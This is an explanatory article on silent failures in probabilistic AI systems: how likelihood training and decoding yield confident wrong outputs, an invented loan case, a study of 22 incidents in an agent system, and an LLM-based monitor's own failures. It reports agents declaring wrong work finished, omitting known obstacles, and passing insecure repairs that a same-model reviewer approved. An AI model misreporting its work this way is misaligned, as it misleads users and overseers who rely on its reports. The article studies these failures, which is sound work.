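# Silent failure and decision traceability in probabilistic AI systems

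## Background on probabilistic systems, their outputs and their records

A probabilistic AI system computes its output from a probability distribution learned from data, rather than from rules people wrote. Image classifiers, credit-scoring models and the language models behind chatbots are examples, as are AI agents, which are language models that call software tools and act on the results. Banks, hospitals, carmakers and public agencies use these systems for decisions with serious consequences.

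*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) uses the term "silent failure" for cases where a probabilistic AI system gives a confident but wrong output with no crash, exception or error code. The mistake may surface months later as an unpaid loan or a missed diagnosis. Someone then has to establish what information the system received, which rule or instruction determined the outcome, and who is responsible. Whether they can do so depends largely on what the organisation stored at the time.

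### How a model assigns probabilities

A credit-scoring model is a simple example of a probabilistic system. It takes facts about an applicant and returns the probability that the applicant will default, say 0.06. Because the applicant either defaults or doesn't, that one number describes the whole distribution.

Text allows no such list. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, calculates that a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) yields roughly 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens. A language model therefore produces a distribution over the next token only, given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

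P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

At each step, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities, which are all greater than zero and add up to one.

Likelihood training sets the model's parameters so that the training examples receive the highest possible probability. A program takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that came next in the text, and averages these losses. The loss is about 0.69 for a token given probability 0.5 and about 4.6 for one given probability 0.01. The program computes the average loss on a small batch of text, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this across the corpus. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that minimising this loss is equivalent to maximum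 likelihood estimation, a standard method in statistics.

Many scoring models learn by the same principle, but from labelled examples, such as loans marked as repaid or not repaid, so their probabilities refer to an event in the world. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining text has no labels marking statements as true or false, and that the model receives only examples of fluent language. A high probability then means "typical, not correct", in Aboulalaâ's phrase. A model can be well calibrated about the next token, meaning that its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, and still give a high probability to a false sentence.

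### What post-training changes

After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer requests. Developers change this in post-training. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of methods for detecting training data, describes three parts of a typical current post-training process. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on selected requests paired with good answers. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and shifts probability towards the preferred one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a reward function scores them, and the training program raises the probability of answers that score well.

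The reward can come from a second model that predicts human rankings, or from fixed rules. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers used fixed rules to reward accurate answers and the right output format.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Aboulalaâ gives the best solution under such a penalty:

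new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model reading a blurred number is equally likely to write a figure or "illegible". If "illegible" earns one unit more reward and β is 1, its probability rises from 50% to about 73%. The figure's probability would rise by the same amount if it earned the extra unit instead. Post-training can therefore strengthen either guessing or restraint, depending on which the developers reward.

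The evidence is mixed on whether training on human feedback makes a model more reliable. Türkoğlu reports an early comparison in which InstructGPT, which was trained this way, added information absent from the supplied text in 21% of cases, against 41% for the older GPT-3. Aboulalaâ, however, warns that optimising a reward concentrates probability on preferred responses without a matching gain in accuracy.

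### How one output is chosen

A probabilistic system has to select one output from its distribution, a step engineers call decoding when the output is text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line of length one, divided into a segment for each token. The dart is most likely to hit the longest segment, but it often lands on another.

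Two adjustments are usually made before each token is drawn. Temperature, written T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. With three candidates at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, while a temperature of 1 changes nothing. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) explains that temperature changes only how widely the draw ranges, not what the model has learned. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold such as 0.95. Without such a cutoff, if implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one, and everything after it builds on it.

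In 2026 the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set temperature to 1.0 by default, according to Aboulalaâ, while the settings inside their consumer products are undisclosed. With sampling, the same request can produce different outputs, so rerunning a system is an unreliable way to find out what it answered the first time.

A classifier usually selects its output by applying a cut-off to a score. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a payment with a fraud score of 0.72 where human review starts at 0.75. The payment passes, and the next stage may receive only the word "pass". The score is then lost unless someone arranged to keep it. Generated text loses the same information, because an income figure that had a probability of 99% looks the same on the page as one that had 40%.

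### Declining, recording and answering for a decision

Abstention means declining to answer or decide, and saying so. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of language models on unanswerable questions, counts "I don't know" as abstention, as well as replies that point out what is wrong with the question. An answer without sufficient caveats does not count. Deferral means passing the case to a person or another system. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a design for company AI systems that allows for both. When the evidence is insufficient, the agent says it lacks information, searches again or hands the request to a human.

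Abstention and deferral both lower coverage, the share of cases that a system answers. Reducing errors this way can require a large loss of coverage. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and was wrong on 26%, while the older o4-mini abstained on 1% and was wrong on 75%. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 22% and 24% respectively. gpt-5-thinking-mini was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

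A decision record is what an organisation stores about one decision, such as the inputs, the system version and the output. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from such records how the decision was made and who contributed to it. Accountability is a relation between people and institutions in which someone must answer for the decision to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) distinguishes records, which provide answerability, from accountability, which also requires that the explanation of a decision can lead to correction, remedy or sanction.

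### An invented loan application

In this invented example, an applicant asks a bank for a loan of €12,000. The bank's written policy requires an average net income of at least €2,500 a month over the last three payslips. Two of her payslips show €2,600 each. The most recent shows €1,700, because her employer has cut her hours, but the photograph of it is too blurred to read. Her true average is €2,300, so under the policy the bank should refuse the loan.

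Suppose first that the bank uses a rule engine, a program of if-then rules that its staff wrote. The program needs three income figures and finds two. It halts with an error code for missing income, and a clerk asks the applicant for a better copy.

Now suppose the bank uses a scoring model trained on past loans. The latest income is missing, so the software that prepares the data fills in the average for past applicants, €2,800. The model returns a default probability of 6%, which is below the bank's cut-off of 8%, so the loan officer sees an approval.

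In the last version, a language-model agent reads the uploaded documents, then calls one tool to query a credit register and another to fill in the loan file. For the blurred month it writes €2,600. The average comes to €2,600, and the agent recommends approval, stating in its summary that three payslips confirm the income. When it wrote the figure for the blurred month, the model may have given "2,600" a probability of 40%, all other amounts together 50%, and "illegible" 10%. Greedy decoding would still select "2,600", and the loan file would not show that the model had given the alternatives a combined probability of 60%.

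*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a credit-risk model whose developers fill gaps in two numeric columns with values from the five most similar records, a more careful method than using a plain average. *To impute or not to impute* (2025) advises against filling gaps with averages or fixed values unless the gaps are completely random. A gap left by an unreadable payslip may well not be random, since an applicant whose income has just fallen has a reason to send a bad photograph.

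There is also work on agents in lending. *MortarBench* (2026) tests them on questions from mortgage loan officers, using 60 days of bank transactions supplied as structured data rather than photographs. For damaged documents, the closest evidence comes from *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested how models read identity cards, receipts and invoices with parts blurred or covered. The models often relied on language patterns and supplied text that was not visible. GPT-4o scored about 30 out of 100 on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 35. These scores are not rates of invention, because GPT-4o did worse on the clear characters (23) than on the degraded ones (36), so other reading or formatting errors must also have affected the results. The models are now old, but *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, still treats reliance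 on language patterns as a current problem for badly degraded pages.

The agent does not have to guess, however. He et al. trained a small model with a reward for leaving a blank where a character was unrecognisable, and its average score reached 58. A prompt can also allow for missing values. *Janus* (2026) includes an instruction for a loan-intake agent to return "null" if the application does not clearly state the amount requested. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a small trial under a single lending policy, the language model flagged missing information that manual reviewers had overlooked, but it tended to give too many warnings.

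Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, doubts that such measures are enough, because a generative component cannot signal failure in a way that a caller can distinguish from an answer. That claim is too strong, since a program can easily recognise a "null". But the objection does hold when the field contains a figure, because the program cannot tell whether the model read it or made it up.

Written rules can also fail silently. A programmer could have set the rule engine to treat a missing payslip as a repeat of the previous one, and it would then have approved the loan without warning, as the agent did.

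### The three claims

Three claims connect the training of such systems to the position of the people they harm:

1. Likelihood training leads to confident answers where abstention or deferral was called for.
2. Silent failure reduces the records left behind.
3. Missing records weaken accountability for harm.

Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. In the loan case, the claim about training fits the agent's €2,600 reasonably well but does not fit the scoring model's €2,800. A data-preparation step that someone chose produced that second figure, and a model trained differently would have received the same number. OpenAI complicates the claim further by attributing much of the persistence of confident errors to tests that count only correct answers and so reward guessing.

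The claim about records can be false even when the output is wrong and the failure is silent. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* proposes logging every retrieval, tool call and model call. Such a log would not have prevented the false €2,600, but if the bank also kept the photograph, an investigator could compare the log with it. Conversely, a visible failure leaves no record if nobody saves the error code. Solozobov finds a gradient across types of system, from a rule engine, which by construction supplies five of the six groups of information that a decision record should hold, to an agent, which supplies none. This gives the claim some support, but Solozobov compares different designs rather than silent and visible failures of the same design.

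Accountability and traceability can exist without each other, although *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) takes the common view that accountability "ultimately depends on traceability". A bank could keep a complete file on a loan when no institution has the power to act on it. If the law made lenders liable for unaffordable loans whatever their records showed, the bank would have to compensate the applicant even if it had lost the file.

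## What counts as a silent failure

A silent failure is a wrong output or action that reaches a user who can act on it, with no signal to that user that anything is wrong. People can still disagree about what makes an output wrong, who the user is, and what counts as a signal.

The choice of standard can considerably change the number of silent failures counted. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested AI agents on designing mechanical parts from written specifications, using a program that measured each part. One task asked for an angle bracket with a base of 60 by 40 mm and a wall 8 mm thick. The bracket is 40 mm deep if the wall stands inside the outline of the base, and 48 mm deep if it stands outside. The grading program counted 40 mm as correct. A mechanical engineer, who judged a sample of the parts without seeing the program's verdicts, assumed 48 mm.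 Of the 31 silent failures in the main experiment, 13 came from this task, and the engineer passed nine of those.

### Signalled and unsignalled failures

Dependable computing, the engineering of systems that people must be able to rely on, classifies failures by whether the user gets a warning. In a signalled failure, a mechanism in the system detects the problem and warns the user. In an unsignalled failure, the user gets no warning. The detection mechanism can also fail, by raising a false alarm or missing a real problem. A silent failure is an unsignalled failure in which the system keeps delivering output.

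Engineers in the same field call a component "fail-silent" if it stops producing output when it fails. Despite the similar name, this is nearly the opposite of a silent failure. It is often a design goal, because a component that sends nothing cannot send wrong data to other components, and a timer can detect a missing message. Yang and Wang list fail-silent behaviour among the failure modes that developers of safety-critical software already analyse under established standards.

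For the invented loan application, the four combinations look like this:

| | The user gets a warning | The user gets no warning |
|---|---|---|
| **A wrong output arrives** | The agent writes €2,600 and marks the figure as a guess | The agent writes €2,600 as if it had read it (silent failure) |
| **No output arrives** | The rule engine halts with an error code | The program stops and sends nothing (fail-silent behaviour) |

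Even a missing output can mislead someone who assumes it means nothing is wrong. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal assistant built on AI agents whose backups to an external drive failed for 60 days. The Mac's security system was blocking both the backup program and the diagnostic tools Wu used to investigate, so the tools returned empty results, which the software recorded as normal. An empty result that is read as "nothing found" when access was denied is a wrong output, and can therefore be a silent failure.

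### Errors, hallucinations, drift and gray failure

Many errors are not silent. In the main experiment of Rodrigues and colleagues, the agents failed 151 of 468 attempts. In 95 of these, the code never produced a valid shape, which is an obvious failure. In another 25, the part was wrong, but the agent did not declare it finished. The remaining 31, about one failure in five, were silent.

Hallucination usually means that a model generates content that neither its sources nor the facts support. A hallucinated income figure is not a silent failure if the agent asks the loan officer to check it. A silent failure can also happen without hallucination. In the loan example, ordinary software filled in an average, so the scoring model received a wrong income of €2,800. Wu found a real case in which the language model behind a weekly review failed to respond. A simple script collected some leftover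 headings, delivered them as the review, and recorded that the model had written it. The output looked plausible enough that the failure went unnoticed for weeks.

Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as real-world conditions become less like the data a model was trained on. It is a trend across many outputs, whereas a silent failure is a single output. Drift makes silent failures more frequent, but an organisation that regularly compares predictions with results can notice the trend and issue a warning.

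A sudden change in conditions can have the same effect. Yang and Wang tested a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator against a safety rule that required its confidence to exceed 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames while a pedestrian was within 30 metres. The detector met the rule in 99% of ordinary scenarios but broke it in 31 of 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. Yang and Wang count all 31 as silent failures. In one of them, though, the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames, so the error was hardly a confident one. The drop was a warning that no other part of the car's software was using. A separate monitor that checked the outputs against the rule caught 29 of the 31 failures and missed two in which the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue.

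According to Wu, Huang and colleagues introduced the term "gray failure" in 2017 for cloud computing components that degrade while monitoring software reports them as healthy. Users generally notice a gray failure because pages load slowly or requests fail. In a silent failure, the monitoring software doesn't detect the problem and the user doesn't notice it either. Wu adds the term "fail-plausible" for a system that turns an internal error into fluent, false text, which gives the user positive evidence that the system is working.

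### Hard cases

Suppose the blurred payslip in the loan example did show €2,600, so the agent guessed correctly. Judged by the accuracy of the figure, nothing failed. But the agent's summary also said that three payslips confirmed the income, which was false whatever the third one showed, because nobody could read it. Wu reports a similar lucky guess. A system alert had ended up in the assistant's chat history, and when the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model invented instructions to give a scheduling program full access to the disk. Weeks later, the investigation of the failed backups showed that this was roughly the right remedy for a different problem. Wu still classes the answer as a fabrication because nothing supported it at the time. This seems right when the task is to report what the evidence shows. When only the result matters, a lucky guess is a success,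 although the same behaviour will probably fail on the next blurred payslip.

Failures are harder to classify when a warning exists but goes unread or leaves out the cause. One component of Wu's system could not find a file it needed and ran without its usual filter for five days. It recorded this in a log that no one read. In another incident, an evening digest failed two days running because a backup model provider's free quota had run out. The provider's response included this information, but three programs in turn each passed on less of it, and the owner received only the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". Wu counts both incidents as silent because no error signal reached a person in a form they could act on, but concedes that reasonable observers might classify two or three of the 22 incidents differently. The digest looks like one of those. Its owner knew that it had failed and lacked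 only the reason, so by the usual engineering distinction the failure was signalled. The unread log entry is a clearer case of silence because it never appeared anywhere the owner would normally look.

If a warning does appear in front of the user, who ignores it, the failure was signalled and the mistake is the user's. There is an exception for warnings that carry no information. A useful warning must appear more often with wrong outputs than with right ones:

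P(warning | output wrong) > P(warning | output right)

A warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't help readers identify wrong answers if it appears under every answer. A wrong answer with such a warning is therefore still a silent failure.

When a calibrated system gives answers at 90% confidence, about one in ten will be wrong. The confidence figure shows the user how large the risk is and separates these answers from those given at 99%, but it cannot identify the wrong answer, because the right ones carry the same figure. Someone who cannot accept a one-in-ten risk can check all ten. The wrong answer is therefore an ordinary error within a disclosed risk, provided that the 90% reached the person who relied on it. If the software passes on only the answer, the same error becomes silent. The stated confidence must also be accurate. When the design agents in the study by Rodrigues and colleagues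 had one attempt and no measurements, their average stated confidence was 97%, but only 64% of their parts were correct.

Finally, the operator may see a failure that the affected person cannot. Suppose the bank's software marks the applicant's income as an estimate, and the loan officer approves the loan anyway. The failure was signalled to the officer but was silent for the applicant, who receives only a contract to sign. Calling a failure silent therefore requires saying for whom, just as calling an output wrong requires stating the standard. The applicant might be better placed to notice the error, since she knows that her employer cut her hours, but she would have to see the figure first.

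### Twenty-two incidents in one agent system

Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which an AI assistant failed while every automated indicator stayed normal, and traced each one to its cause. Wu owns and operates the assistant, which keeps a store of notes, runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends Wu digests and analyses through messaging apps. It can use models from eight providers. By the end of the study, Wu had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks in place.

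Eight of the incidents, the largest group, involved a skipped operational step or a diagnostic tool that could not work. For example, Wu had written, tested and installed a new daily analysis, but it never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. In five incidents, a program suppressed an error or removed information about its cause. Four came from code whose assumptions did not match how the system was set up, and one from a quirk of the operating system. In the last four, an error or unlabelled material turned into false content.

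Wu reports silences lasting from 13 hours to 60 days, although the study also describes a nine-hour outage during which three alarms failed. The 13-hour silence began when the agent finished a task and saved a note in HEARTBEAT.md, a file name that the surrounding software reserved for a special purpose. Any text in that file caused the model to answer every message with a short acknowledgement code, which the messaging gateway then removed. The owner received no replies, even though every component was working as designed. Wu found that the length of a silence had little to do with how complicated the code was. The longest silences arose where working parts interacted, such as a backup script and the operating system's permission rules, and no test covered those interactions.

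People found about 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing something odd, such as a digest that looked shallow or an analysis that had not arrived. Wu calls this share qualitative, so it is safer to read it as "most" than as a measurement. Still, it shows that silent failures can be detected. The automated tests found almost none, partly because any failure they caught would have been left out of the collection.

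Wu also reviewed how the checks had performed in 15 of the incidents. None of the checks in place beforehand could have fully caught the incident, though in two cases they might have given a partial warning. In 12 cases, the problem lay in an aspect of the system that nobody had thought to check. Wu judged that the checks added afterwards now block the same class of failure, at least by half, in 13 of the 15 cases. This is an assessment of the new checks, not a count of recurrences they stopped. Repairs without a general check did not hold well. Two days after Wu fixed a missing line of code in one script, the same omission turned up in eight others, because an automated tool had edited all of them in the same way.

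The four incidents with false content are the most distinctive part of the study. In one, a nightly job was looking for themes across about 290 notes:

1. A malformed character in a web text cut short a request to the language model, and the server answered with an error message.
2. A logging function wrote that message to the channel that the job used for data, so the error text was stored as if it were a finding from the notes.
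3. A second request asked the model to find patterns in these findings. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
4. The system sent the analysis to the owner as a routine report.

The most important repair was a single change that sent diagnostic messages to a separate channel. In another of the four incidents, the model had a list of recent research papers as background and announced a public release of the owner's project, with a version number that existed only in an internal change log. Wu thinks the model behaved as trained in all four cases, completing whatever context it received, and that the fault lay in the material the system supplied. This view doesn't quite fit the weekly review, where a script produced the false content. It also doesn't explain why the model did not reject a page of error codes as a source of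 themes, which is part of the debate over why models guess.

These findings come from one system, on one computer, with one unusually attentive owner over eight weeks, and Wu does not expect the frequencies to hold elsewhere. Wu and Claude, the AI model that helped build the system and draft the paper, classified the incidents themselves, without independent annotators. The collection also leaves out every failure that was still silent when the study ended, so the longest time a failure can stay silent could be well above 60 days.

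### A monitor with silent failures of its own

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, October 2026) reports an attempt to automate the reading that had uncovered most of the failures. The new monitor applies five fixed rules, each drawn from a past incident, to the assistant's reports. One rule, for example, looks for error codes in text meant for the owner. If a rule finds a match, a language model judges the report and must quote its evidence. The software discards any quotation that does not appear word for word in the report.

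When tested with only its fixed rules, the monitor recognised all six known fabrications and raised no false alarms on four sound reports, but it missed all four fabrications of a new kind, such as an invented conference acceptance. It flagged nothing in 12 days of live operation. Before looking at the data, Wu had committed to treating such a result as an absence of evidence, and so reports the monitor's live precision as undefined.

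To build the test, Wu labelled 24 incidents, the original 22 and two later ones, by whether they would have been visible to a monitor that reads reports. Three would have been fully visible and five partly. The other sixteen left no user-facing text for the monitor to read. Wu counts a failure as silent if its error signal never reached a person in usable form, which includes jobs that never ran and backups that were never made. If a silent failure requires a wrong output that reaches its user, perhaps a third of the incidents qualify. The long silences and the 70% figure therefore describe a broader group of faults than confident wrong answers.

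Wu counted ten silent failures in the monitor itself during development. It once reported that an intact document was cut off, because it had read only the first 2,000 characters and treated the end of that sample as the end of the document. For about two months, its automated tests wrote invented failures into the real performance history. On the day Wu allowed its verdicts to affect the quality scores, the reports carried a label confirming this, but the scores did not change because the software added the verdicts after preparing the scoring request. The monitor's normal operation alone revealed none of the ten. People found them by auditing the code, checking the data or doubting the monitor's reports, in one case after a remark in a report prompted Wu to investigate.

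At least four of the ten were only potential silent failures, because Wu discovered the faults before they had produced a wrong result. One was a switch that would have had no effect. The other six are enough to support the warning in Wu's earlier study that a monitor built on a language model can fail in the same ways as the system it monitors.

### Wrong work reported as finished

An agent that completes a task usually also reports that it has done so, and a false report of this kind is easier to count than a failure in a live system. Rodrigues and colleagues define the silent-failure rate as

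P(valid shape and claim of completion and at least one failed check)

Four models each attempted 13 design tasks, with 122 checks in all, three times under each of three arrangements. Agents that wrote the design in one attempt, without measurements, failed silently in 22 of 156 attempts (14.1%). Agents that received measurements of each draft, and could not declare a part finished until they had received those of the final version, failed silently in 5 of 156 (3.2%). A team of planner, coder and checker, with the same model in all three roles, failed silently in 4 of 156 (2.6%) but completed fewer parts correctly than the agents with measurements.

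Requiring agents to measure a new draft before declaring it finished seems to matter more than the measurements themselves. When the researchers dropped this requirement but supplied the same measurements, silent failures rose from 5 to 14, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.056). The accuracy of completion claims is stronger evidence, since 96% were correct with the requirement and 68% without it.

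On the 31 silent failures in these 468 attempts, the agents' stated confidence averaged 0.93 and never fell below 0.60. The study also reports 48 silent failures in 519 attempts, for a partly overlapping set that includes earlier runs and a fifth model. When the researchers made their grading program stricter and regraded these attempts, 18 verdicts changed from pass to fail and none from fail to pass. This revealed 17 of the 48 silent failures, which the benchmark had previously missed. The grading program probably also fails some parts that are acceptable. The engineer, a co-author of the paper, agreed that the part was wrong in only 19 of the 31 cases, and most of the disagreement was over the angle bracket.

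In one attempt, DeepSeek-V3.2 designed a bushing whose bore stopped halfway through. In its final reply, the model noted that the bore was half the required length, then ended with "DONE" and a confidence of 0.60. The researchers count this as a silent failure because the agent declared the part finished. A program that searched only for "DONE" would have missed the warning that an engineer reading the whole reply would have seen.

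The models in this study are no longer the strongest available, and their silent failure rates varied widely. In single attempts, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed silently 21% of the time and Qwen3.7-Max 8%. The study used only 13 tasks, and two of them accounted for most of the silent failures, so the comparison between arrangements is more informative than any single rate.

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) counted silent failures in software repair. They ran seven agent frameworks, all using the small model GPT-4o-mini, on 150 Python tasks with security problems. This produced 1,030 usable traces, each a record of one framework's work on one task. A repair counted as a possible silent failure if it passed the syntax check and the functional tests but a security scanner or a risk score flagged it. Of the 252 candidates, manual review confirmed 170,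 or 16.5% of all usable traces.

In 82 of the 170 cases the agent left out a necessary protection. In one example, an agent had to repair code that passed outside input to the operating system as a command. It limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the repair passed. In 36 cases the agent added a defence that an attacker could get around, and in 52 the repair created a new weakness. Several frameworks also used the same model as a reviewer, and in the most common patterns the reviewer approved the insecure code.

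These failures were silent only relative to the tests. A company that ran the same security scanner before accepting a repair would have received a warning in many cases. Bai and colleagues did not require the agent to express confidence, and their count includes 39 partial repairs that removed some of the danger. They chose tasks to find varied kinds of failure rather than to form a representative sample, and GPT-4o-mini is a weak model by current standards. For these reasons, the 16.5% cannot be compared directly with the 14.1% in the design study, and neither figure is an estimate for current agents in general.

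*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports more recent tests of the two models OpenAI released in November 2026. They scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes the omitted obstacles as known ones, according to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In the platform crisis in Wu's study, by contrast, the model had no reliable account of what had gone wrong. An agent that knows a file is missing could warn the user, and if it doesn't, the user may mistake an incomplete result for a complete one. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the behaviour can be at least partly corrected.

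## Whether training for likelihood produces confident guesses

The claim that likelihood training leads to confident answers where a system should have declined rests on four premises:

1. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen them can only spread its probability over plausible answers.
2. The training text contains few examples of declining that match the model's own gaps, so little of that probability goes to "I don't know".
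3. The output step prints one answer and discards the probabilities of the others.
4. Post-training rewards answers more than it rewards declining, so it does not correct the problem.

Only the premises about unseen facts and missing examples concern likelihood training itself. Output selection depends on the surrounding software, and rewards depend on the developers. A confident wrong answer can therefore have causes that changing the training loss would not remove.

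### What the loss rewards

Log loss, the quantity that likelihood training minimises, does not reward overconfidence. If an event happens in a share p of cases and a model gives it probability q, the average loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

This is lowest when q equals p, and the same holds when there are more than two outcomes.

Suppose someone asks a model when a small-town bridge opened, and the evidence in its training text makes one date 40% likely and two others 30% each. A model that gives these probabilities has an average loss of 1.09. A model that gives the first date 90% and the others 5% each has an average loss of 1.84, because one of the other dates is right 60% of the time, and the loss is then 3.0. Likelihood training therefore favours the less confident model.

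Greedy decoding then prints the first date. The user reads that the bridge opened on 4 May 1931 and sees no trace of the other two candidates. Over many such questions, these answers are wrong 60% of the time. Sampling does slightly worse, since the date it draws is the true one with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3², or 34%. Log loss does not prevent the software from displaying all three dates.

The guarantee about log loss applies to the average over all possible cases. In a finite training set, each example has only one recorded outcome, and a model that can memorise the examples can keep lowering its loss by pushing the predicted probabilities of those outcomes towards 100%. A scoring model trained on the same loans over many passes can become overconfident as a result. The problem is smaller in pretraining, which usually goes through most of its text only a few times. OpenAI reprints a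 chart in which the pretrained GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. After reinforcement learning, its probabilities matched its accuracy less closely.

### Errors on unseen facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of OpenAI's paper that appeared in *Nature*, prove that a calibrated pretrained model will make certain errors even if its training text contains none. The proof connects generating text with judging whether a text is valid. It divides all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, then defines a test in which half the examples come from the training distribution and half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test, by labelling a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is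 the number of possible errors. The result is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of examples that the classifier labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the 1/|E| threshold and the total probability of those same texts in the training distribution.

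The classifier can go wrong by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid text. Every error it accepts has more than 1/|E| of the model's probability, so a model whose classifier accepts many errors also generates many. If a large share of real text falls below this threshold and is rejected, a calibrated model places about the same share of its own output there, give or take δ. Valid texts below the threshold have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, since each has no more than 1/|E|, so the rest of that share must be errors.

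A birthday example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model knows nothing about when a person was born and gives all 365 dates the same probability. That probability, 1/365, is just under the classifier's threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It is wrong on the valid half of the test and right on the other half, so err_iiv is one half. With one valid date, 364 wrong ones and a δ of zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is almost the same.

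OpenAI gives a reason to expect δ to be small after pretraining, which matters because the bound means little when δ is large. If we multiply the model's probability for every text above the threshold by the same factor, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one, the log loss changes at a rate whose magnitude is exactly δ when the factor is one. If δ is not zero, a slight change in the factor would therefore lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum.

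The share of facts a model has never seen determines how often it has to guess. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing puts that share at roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues contrast birthdays with the capitals of countries, which appear so often that models rarely get them wrong.

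The model can still be right about the birthdays it saw once. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) describes a learner that remembers every fact it has seen, even once, guesses only on the others, and comes close to the minimum error rate. The number of facts seen once only indicates how many remain unseen.

The 20% figure also assumes a very large training set. In the OpenAI version, the full bound for N training examples subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N. With 100 million examples, 20% becomes about 18%, and with one million it becomes about 8%. The theorem further assumes that the facts are random and unrelated, and that users ask about them as often as the training text mentions them. These assumptions suit facts like birthdays but are a poor fit for questions whose answers follow from other things the model has learned.

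Some confident errors occur even when the answer doesn't depend on unseen facts. OpenAI's researchers asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and across ten separate trials the model DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out before answering, reliably counted one. A better model fixes this kind of error, but reasoning can't recover a birthday that isn't in the training data.

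### Few examples of declining

The bound still holds if the training text includes "I don't know", because the theorem already allows for such text. The learner in the supplement shows why. On a question it has never seen answered, it declines to answer at exactly the rate found in the training distribution. If writers answer a question 70% of the time and admit ignorance the other 30%, the learner declines 30% of the time and guesses the other 70%, and its guesses are nearly always wrong.

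Training text reflects what its writers knew, but the model has different gaps in its knowledge. People who write down a birthday generally know it. A bank's completed loan files would have the same bias, because a clerk who cannot read a payslip usually asks for another copy before filing the application. Those files would give a model very few examples of fields marked "illegible", even if unreadable photographs were common.

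Ordinary pretraining text includes the phrase "I don't know", but it cannot supply many cases where the phrase appears and the model itself doesn't know the answer, because people wrote most of the text without any knowledge of the model. Developers can create such cases after pretraining by finding questions the model gets wrong and training it to decline them. Instructing a model to answer only if it knows may not be enough. OpenAI describes giving DeepSeek-V3 this instruction and asking for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

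### Grading that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that post-training removes many of these errors. They attribute the rest to an incentive to guess. When a test marks each answer as right or wrong, a guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. So guessing is the better strategy whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday, where the chance of being right is 1 in 365. Developers use such scores to choose between training methods and versions of a model, so they tend to keep the ones that guess.

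OpenAI reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know." The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still score that response below a fair answer that contains some made-up details.

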